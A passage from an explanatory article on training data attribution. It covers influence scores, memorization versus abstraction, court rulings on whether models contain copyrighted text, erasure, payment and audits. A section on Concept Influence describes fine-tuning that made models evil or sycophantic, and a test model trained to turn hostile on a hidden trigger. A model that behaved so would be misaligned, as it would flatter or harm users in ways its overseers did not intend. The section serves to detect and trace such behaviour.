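In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. That 1% is 50,000 of the five million passages, so even this share of the influence was spread over many passages. The researchers call the measure crude because leaving out negative scores distorts the total.

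The highest scores declined smoothly, with no passage far ahead of the rest. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. For the eight outputs the researchers plotted, no passage reached 1 in the largest model, and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce these outputs from many passages together.

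As the models got larger, the influential passages shared less wording with the output. For an output that solved a problem about a girl who sold clips to her friends, the highly ranked passages included a legal text about clips in an elevator accident for the smallest model, and an explanation of how to calculate the average number of friends in a group for the largest. The researchers also translated two outputs into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the originals' ten most influential English passages influenced the translations. They had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

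All these comparisons used the same outputs, so the change in word overlap came from model size. An auditor therefore couldn't use one overlap threshold for all models. Model size mattered less for simple facts, where the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information even for the smallest model.

Grosse and colleagues also tested word order with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote possible training sentences and calculated how much each would influence a model completing the name. Reworded sentences had high influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

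This resembles the reversal curse and is a problem for overlap measures that ignore word order, such as BM25, which would give "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" and "the first President was Zorald Pfaff" the same score. But influence functions only describe small changes to a finished model, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a model could learn to reverse facts over a full training run.

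### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how pretraining documents influence models' answers to factual and reasoning questions. The researchers used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and asked each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For every answer, they scored the influence of the same sample of five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

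| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Average correlation of scores between two factual questions | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Pairs of slope questions whose correlation exceeded that of any slope question with a non-reasoning question | 120 of 190 | 138 of 190 |

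The first two rows fit the hypothesis, but the sample contained few complete answers to the reasoning questions. When the researchers searched part of it for answers ranked below the top 500, they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. They also found documents with individual steps for 13 of them. The low ranking of these documents is better evidence that the model wasn't retrieving its working from them.

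The strongest evidence for abstraction is that slope questions with different numbers shared influential documents. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or as a formula. To check whether the overlap arose merely because the questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues added control questions, such as one that stated the slope of a line and then asked for it. In the smaller model, the influence scores for this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real ones.

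Layout also mattered. Two slope answers with different numbers but identical steps and formatting had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same numerical result but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The answers to a question about the symbol for gold and one about the larva of a housefly had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both were short and ended in a quoted word. The researchers concluded that superficial similarities explained most of the sharing for linear equations.

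Influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones, contrary to the hypothesis. Among the top 500 documents, influence fell with rank *r* roughly in proportion to *r*<sup>−*α*</sup>, so a larger *α* means more concentration. For questions that the larger model answered correctly, *α* averaged 0.36 for reasoning and 0.32 for facts. With these values, the document ranked 100th has about 19% of the top document's influence for a reasoning question and 23% for a factual one.

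This difference is small and may be noise. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. But Ruis and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation for the difference, that a fact has to appear many times in the training data for a model to retain it, so many documents share the influence.

Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. This is consistent with the result for concentration because, as with output A, every score can be lower without the influence being more evenly distributed.

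Sampling is a more serious problem for rare sources. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would be less than 0.05% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If a model had learned a fact from a single document, the sample would almost certainly not include that document. Even a passage with 100 copies in the full data would have only about a 4% chance of appearing. If the real source is missing from the sample, the concentration of the remaining scores provides no information about it.

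Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for reasoning, because the influential documents they found were relevant and also influenced answers to similar questions. Their argument is convincing for questions about slopes, but it doesn't apply to recall of a rare passage or fact.

The influential documents also differed between the two models, although both had trained on the same data. For the 36 questions put to both, the two models' influence scores had an average correlation of 0.02. When asked for the capital of Belgium, the models gave identical answers, but the correlation was only 0.19.

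### Outputs that resemble no training text

Researchers can check whether the training data contain anything similar to an output, rather than search for its source. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. An earlier version, *Un-Attributability*, introduced the term "un-attributable" for an output when nothing in the pretraining data has a similar meaning.

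The researchers divided the training data into chunks of 512 tokens and represented the meaning of each chunk as a list of numbers. For every output, they retrieved the 100 closest chunks and used a slower, more precise model to find the best match among them. They divided the best match's similarity score by the median score for comparable human writing from outside the training data. A result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as that human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer. This is a matched comparison of meaning instead of exact wording.

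SmolLM's text scored about 1 when it continued a 1,000-token extract from a document it had not trained on, and higher when it wrote without a prompt. Correct solutions to maths problems also scored higher than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write a solution. A model could therefore look less original when solving maths problems than when chatting, even if it had learned to calculate.

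A low score can also reflect a mistake. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88. A fine-tuned version of the same model warned of a digestive blockage and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the benchmark's answer is that gum passes through the digestive system.

If a thorough search finds no similar text, the model was probably not reciting or closely paraphrasing a single document. Finding similar text is much weaker evidence that it was, because the training data will contain something close to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" however the model learned it. Davydov and colleagues warn against using their scores to identify memorized content or make claims about provenance.

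### Methods that assume few texts matter

Some attribution methods assume that influence is concentrated in a few training texts. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses compressive sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements if nearly all the numbers are zero. It puts each training text in several random groups and estimates how each group affects an output. If the groups with the largest effects have one text in common, that text is probably influential.

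Finding *k* influential texts among *n* requires a number of groups roughly proportional to *k* ln(*n*/*k*). For 50 influential texts among 11.4 million, this expression comes to about 617, and the researchers used 1,000 groups. They learned small adjustments to the finished model's internal states that imitate the effect of training on each group, so they didn't have to retrain the model each time.

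If *y* lists the groups' effects, *M* records which texts are in which groups and *w* contains the unknown influence scores, STRIDE chooses the *w* that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - Mw\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first part measures how badly the scores explain the groups' effects. The second is the sum of the scores' absolute values multiplied by a constant *λ*, and it pushes most scores to exactly zero.

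For pretrained models, STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to between 53 and 56 texts per output. The second part of the formula favours short lists, so this is not evidence that outputs depend on about 50 texts. In fine-tuning experiments, the typical number ranged from 16,732 to 80,672, depending on the dataset. Dagli and colleagues checked concentration separately on image classifiers, but they used STRIDE's scores, so the same objection applies.

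STRIDE's predictions for pretraining correlated at only 0.16 to 0.18 with the measured effects of changing the training data. These correlations were higher than those of the other methods compared, but too low to settle how influence is distributed.

### Copied passages and facts with one source

When the training data contains many copies of a passage, the influence on that passage can be spread across many texts even if the model recites it. Grosse and colleagues tested six famous passages that their models could complete, and the top 100 training texts for each contained near-identical wording. For three sentences of the Gettysburg Address, the highest score was 0.452, enough to raise the probability of the continuation by about 57%. For the first line of *Anna Karenina*, the top text was a review of another novel that quoted the line. Its score was 0.009, a rise of less than 1%.

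Measuring concentration text by text would misclassify such passages as abstracted knowledge. Merging near-copies before measuring concentration would correct the error, as would checking word overlap. But both corrections work only if the copies rank high enough for the auditor to notice them, and a test of leaked exam problems suggests they often don't.

In that test, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on web text that included a set of maths problems, with 100 copies of each. The resulting models solved 82% to 90% of these leaked problems, but only about 10% to 12% of comparable problems not in the data. For one of these models, the researchers checked the scores that LoGRA, a gradient method, had given the copies of 45 leaked problems. The copy ranked near the top for 15 problems, ranked near the bottom with a strongly negative score for 12, and scored close to zero for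 the other 18.

Some of the scores near zero could result from redundancy or from the small gradients of text that a model already predicts confidently. Searching by similarity found copies for 90% of the problems the model had memorized and 94% of those it hadn't, so high overlap showed that a copy existed, but not that it had affected the model.

A fact with only one source causes the opposite error, because concentrated influence would wrongly suggest recitation. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, each person's birthday appeared in only one biography, so influence on the date should be highly concentrated. Yet when pretraining also included questions about other people, the models could usually give the date in answer to a new question, which shows abstracted knowledge.

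Without those added questions, a model might be able to continue the biography but not answer questions about it. The date would still have only one source, and influence could be just as concentrated. Concentration depends mostly on how many texts could have taught the model something, not on whether the model can use what it learned.

### Which measurements would classify each case

Combining the measurements avoids some of these errors. The table shows the patterns expected from these experiments and arguments if the influence scores are accurate and the search covers the whole training collection.

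| Case | Concentration before merging near-copies | Concentration after merging near-copies | Word overlap | Influential texts shared with similar outputs | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous speech, recited | Low | High | High | Few | Depends on whether the model also learned the content |
| Rare fact that the model can only recite | High | High | High | Few | Fails |
| Rare fact that the model can use | High | High | Partial | Few that state the fact, but perhaps many that teach how to answer | Passes |
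| Common fact, such as Poland's capital | Low | Low | Partial, often only one of the names | Some | Passes |
| Calculating a slope | Low | Low | Low, apart from standard steps | Many | Passes with new numbers |

Merging near-copies separates the famous speech from the common fact, and sharing helps separate the common fact from the slope, but only the reworded questions reliably separate the two rare facts. The difference in word overlap can come from the question itself, because a prompt copied from the biography shares more words with it than a new question does.

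An auditor should therefore test the model's behaviour first. A matched comparison can show whether the model has memorized a particular wording, and reworded questions can show whether it can use the content. The spread of influence is more useful afterwards, for determining whether the output has one main source, many interchangeable ones, or a body of related examples.

The layers where influence acts may also help separate recall from abstraction. In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues tested, influence on famous quotations was mostly in the upper layers, while influence on maths, programming and translation was mostly in the middle ones. But influence on simple facts was also in the upper layers, so this measurement would not distinguish a fact about Warsaw from a recited quotation.

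None of these studies tested whether combining concentration, overlap and sharing correctly classifies outputs already known to be recited or abstracted. For grammar, Dai and colleagues came closest to validating sharing. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on other phenomena in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points on those in different categories. They didn't test whether the measurements could distinguish grammatical knowledge from recitation.

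To test this properly, researchers could plant passages and invented facts in the training data, varying the number of copies and the range of wordings independently. They would label each output as recall or abstraction based on the model's behaviour, using matched comparisons and reworded questions, then check whether the influence measurements predicted the labels for held-out items. They would also need to retrain the model without the planted texts, because an influence pattern could predict the label correctly even if the attribution method ranked the wrong texts highest.

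## What an audit can claim

An auditor may want to claim that a model contains a certain text, that it learned a fact from a certain source, that the source deserves a share of payment, or that some of the training data gave the model a tendency, such as flattering users. Evidence that is enough for one of these claims can give almost no support to another.

### The model contains this text

To support this claim, an audit has to show that the text scores higher than matched texts the model never saw. Courts have relied on other evidence, and two of them reached opposite conclusions in November 2025.

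In the first case, the German royalty collector for songwriters and composers, GEMA, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. A regional court in Munich ruled that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics and that this infringed copyright. The court called the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" but did not settle how memorization works in detail, according to passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the lyrics' tokens were "often close to 100%". The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that copyright law allows text and data mining, because keeping the lyrics in the model served no analytical purpose.

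Probabilities that high are strong evidence. The joint probability of 50 tokens at 99% each is tens of thousands of times the threshold for Wikipedia passages of that length. But lyrics need their own controls, such as newer songs with as much repetition, because a chorus is easy to predict once it has appeared.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying. This is a legal argument, and OpenAI's intent makes no difference to whether its models memorized the lyrics.

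The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. The High Court never decided whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful (University of London, *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, 2026), because Getty dropped that part of its claim after Stability argued that the training took place abroad. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy". The court held that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, according to the law firm Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*.

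The judgment quoted an expert report, which Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* reproduces in part. According to the report, such models learn "the statistics of patterns" instead of storing their training data. This general description of how the models learn would also fit a language model that can recite a novel. To find out whether Stable Diffusion had memorized a particular photograph, someone would have to test that photograph.

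Both cases went to appeal. The Munich case is pending at the city's higher regional court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was a new question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a model could count as an infringing copy even if its developers trained it abroad, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

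A case at the Court of Justice of the European Union had a more basic gap in the evidence. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Gemini's models had trained on the publisher's articles. The chatbot can fetch articles from the web while it answers (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), so an answer that closely follows an article may not be evidence of training on it. Szpunar still discussed training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but described some of those views as provisional.

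American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to take a practical approach and treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article discusses.) Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, took the broader view that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it if somebody could reconstruct a substantial portion by any means.

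The difference matters for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts, and a court might not consider that many attempts straightforward. An expert witness should therefore report both figures, along with the prompts and the number of attempts, because either figure alone could mislead a court that had not yet chosen between the two legal tests.

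### The model learned this fact from this source

To support this claim, an auditor has to show that the source was in the training data, that it states the fact, that the model can use the fact in new wordings, and that removing the source makes a difference. Text-matching tools help only with the first two.

With OLMoTrace, for example, a user can open a matching document and see whether it states the fact. But OLMoTrace would return the same documents if a person had typed the response. A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the source may word the fact differently.

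Deleting the source and retraining tests the causal part of the claim, but the retrained model may still get the fact right. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, it still got 60% of the known facts right. If a fact remains after retraining, an auditor can conclude that the source wasn't necessary, but not that it had no effect during the original training.

### What erasure can establish

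European data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data deleted. A developer that says it has erased someone's data may mean that it deleted the documents from its training collection, that the model no longer outputs the information, or that the model now behaves as if it had never trained on those documents. Deleting documents from the collection does not by itself stop a model already trained on them from reciting them.

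Unlearning methods change a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining it from scratch. Developers often test them by prompting the model for the deleted information. Suppose a model gave a private telephone number with probability 0.9 before unlearning and 0.0001 afterwards. A tester who took only the most probable answer would never see the number, but one who sampled about 30,000 answers would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

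An unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the data. If the retrained model gave the number a probability of one in ten million, unlearning would have left the number 1,000 times too likely. A model retrained without one website would still name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, because that fact is widely known, so an unlearned model that does the same hasn't failed. If it could no longer name Warsaw, unlearning would have removed more than the website's contribution.

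Retraining a large model for every request is impractical, so most erasure claims have to be narrower. A developer can say that it deleted the listed documents and that, in tests with stated prompts and numbers of attempts, the model was no more likely to produce the information than comparable information absent from its training data. This doesn't establish that no trace remains, because extraction tests usually fail to recover known training passages even when nobody has tried to remove them.

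According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's suggestions include output filters, licences and retraining future versions. A filter can stop users from seeing the lyrics but leaves the parameters unchanged, so it would help more under a legal test based on what users can extract than under one based on what the model contains.

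### This source deserves this share of payment

Under the simplest proposal for payment by influence, a developer would set aside some revenue and divide it among data providers in proportion to the calculated influence of their texts on the outputs the developer sold. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, list copyright compensation among the applications of attribution that researchers have studied. They write that typical outside users include data providers who want to check how their own contributions rank.

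Even with perfect scores, the parties would have to agree on how to turn scores into payments. Suppose publisher A has two texts with scores of 6 and −2 for an output, and publisher B has one text with a score of 4. Counting negative scores gives each publisher a total of 4 and an equal share of the money, while ignoring them gives A 60%. Shapley values would settle some of these choices, but only by adopting a particular view of fairness.

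The scores are also unstable. Ruis and colleagues found that the influence scores of two models trained on the same data had an average correlation of only 0.02. If developers paid publishers according to such scores, a publisher's income could change completely when a developer released a larger model, even if the training data stayed the same.

An audit's results also depend on the choice of method. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that use the same kind of gradients and curvature. Their scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four datasets, and less on the fourth. At a correlation of 0.4, one method's scores account for about 16% of the variation in the other's. There was good reason for the scores to differ, because one method measured influence on particular answers and the other measured influence on a general trait. But a payment contract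 would have to specify which kind of influence it pays for.

Zhang and colleagues found that even untrained models could produce informative attribution scores. This helps people who can't afford to train a model, but it is a problem for basing payments on the scores, because it suggests that they partly reflect similarities in the data that exist before any model has learned from it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the linear datamodeling score, the usual test of accuracy, can't show how well a method works for one particular trained model, which is what a publisher would want to know about the model on sale.

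Measuring whole catalogues would be more reliable than scoring single texts, because a large group is more likely to have an effect larger than the noise. With 20 publishers, a developer would need at least 20 extra training runs, each leaving out one publisher's catalogue. At Olmo 3's 47 days per run, this would take about two and a half years on the same cluster, not counting any repeat runs. An auditor can report the effect of each catalogue, but these effects don't determine a fair price.

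### This data gave the model this disposition

Ordinary influence functions trace one output at a time, but a disposition appears across many outputs. If an auditor traces a single cruel answer about revenge that also mentions privacy law, the search may find training examples about privacy law rather than cruelty.

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues introduced, traces the trait instead. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, and earlier research had found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement. Write *v* for such a direction and *f<sub>v</sub>*(*x*) for how strongly the model's numbers point along it when it processes the text *x*. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of *f<sub>v</sub>*. With the sign chosen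 so that a positive score means that training example *z* strengthened the trait, the score is

$$I_v(z) \;=\; -\,\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{*})$$

The rest of the formula is the same as for an ordinary influence function. For *x*, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly, usually the top five.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The four datasets covered political opinions, medical advice, computer code and maths solutions. Half of each dataset was good and half was bad, such as advice to skip insulin doses or code with security holes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, ranked the training examples, then retrained the models either without the highest-ranked examples or on those alone. Another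 language model scored the results for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

Removing the top examples substantially lowered the trait in Qwen, and training on only the top 10–20% could make it more evil than training on everything. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full code dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected part. Llama didn't become misaligned after training on insecure code, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

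Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, but it wasn't always the best method. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did better on opinions and medical advice while using less compute. It measures how much further a training answer points along *v* than the answer the model would have given by itself. The vector filter is even simpler and measures only how far the training answer points along *v*. The times below are for scoring 1,000 examples and exclude preparing the curvature estimate.

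| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where the bad examples are wrong sums that don't look evil. It did very well on OpenAssistant, a real collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees in which only about 2–3% of the content is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When it was fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

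An auditor doesn't always know which trait to look for. In a small test, the researchers trained a 33-million-parameter model to give hostile answers whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. They looked for directions in the model's internal numbers that were new after this training, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training data by the best of these new directions gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. A score of 1 would mean every example with the trigger ranked above every example without it.

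These experiments are good evidence about groups of examples because they include retraining, but as with Dai and colleagues' 60,000 sentences, they don't validate any single example's score. The ranking started from answers to the questions the researchers used to measure the trait, so it might work less well for bad behaviour those questions don't reveal. All the removals were from fine-tuning data, so the experiments can't show how much pretraining contributed to the disposition. An auditor could conclude that a specified group of fine-tuning examples raised a specified trait score by a certain amount on a particular set of questions.

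### Auditing from outside

Most people who want an audit have neither the training data nor the model's parameters. They may only be able to ask the model questions and read its answers.

Auditors can still run a matched comparison, using texts published after the model's training cutoff as controls, provided they can switch off web search. If the service doesn't report token probabilities, they have to count how often a passage appears in the model's output, which misses many passages that token probabilities would reveal. A passage with 100 times the probability needed to pass the Wikipedia test would still have about a 40% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts.

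Zhang and colleagues studied outsiders who have the training data but not the trained model. They can train a substitute on the same data and calculate influence scores from the substitute. Its scores were close to the real model's when both belonged to the same architecture family, even if they differed in size. The scores did not match when the substitute had a different architecture, even when the researchers also trained it to imitate the real model's answers.

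Attribution requires access to the training data, because without it there are no texts to score. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary that lists a website doesn't show whether a particular page or sentence from it was in the data.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
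| Answers only | Matched comparison by repeated sampling | The model memorized this text or a near-duplicate, if it reproduces the text often enough |
| Token probabilities | Matched comparison that includes unlikely text | The same, for many more texts |
| Parameters, but no training data | The same, plus influence scores for the auditor's own texts | The same; the scores only suggest which of those texts to investigate |
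| Training data, but no model | Text search and a substitute model | The data state this fact, and a similar model depends on these texts |
| Both, and enough computing power to retrain | Removal experiments | These texts, as a group, caused this behaviour |

### A worked audit

Suppose a chatbot says that the architect Marta Zielinska was born on 14 March 1951. The publisher of a biographical dictionary claims that the model learned the date from its entry on her, and the developer agrees to an audit with full access. The person, the documents and the results are invented.

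1. **Fix the question.** The auditor turns off web search and saves the exact version of the model. The measurement is the probability of the right date compared with 19 other plausible dates, so guessing would give 0.05. The auditor also decides how similar two documents must be to count as copies.
2. **Test for recitation.** The auditor gives the model the start of the dictionary entry and compares its score with those of entries written after the cutoff. The entry doesn't pass, so the auditor makes no claim that the model memorized its wording.
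3. **Test for usable knowledge.** The model gives the right date in answer to ten new wordings of the question. It can also say whether Zielinska was older than another architect, so it can use the date and not only repeat it.
4. **Search the training data.** Exact matching finds the dictionary entry and a copy on another website. A search for the name finds an obituary that gives the date in different words.
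5. **Look for other candidates.** Influence scores point to several pages about Polish architects. None of them mentions the date, but the auditor notes them in case the model still knows the date after the next step.
6. **Remove and retrain.** The developer has a saved copy of the model from before these documents first appeared in training. It repeats the rest of the training eight times for each row of the table, and single runs typically differ by about 0.03.

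| Documents removed | Average probability of the right date |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Three unrelated biographies | 0.90 |
| Dictionary entry and its copy | 0.89 |
| Obituary | 0.88 |
| Dictionary entry, its copy and the obituary | 0.06 |

With eight runs per row, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance. The fall to 0.06 is too large to be chance, and it leaves the model hardly better than guessing. Removing the pages about Polish architects is unnecessary.

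The strongest conclusion the auditor can write is that, in this model's training, either the dictionary entry with its copy or the obituary was enough to teach the model this date, and that the model would not have known the date if all three documents had been left out. The publisher can't claim that the model learned the date from the dictionary alone. If Zielinska asked for the date to be erased, deleting the dictionary entry and its copy would not be enough. The publisher and the newspaper that printed the obituary could agree to share a payment equally, but the audit would not show that an equal split was right.
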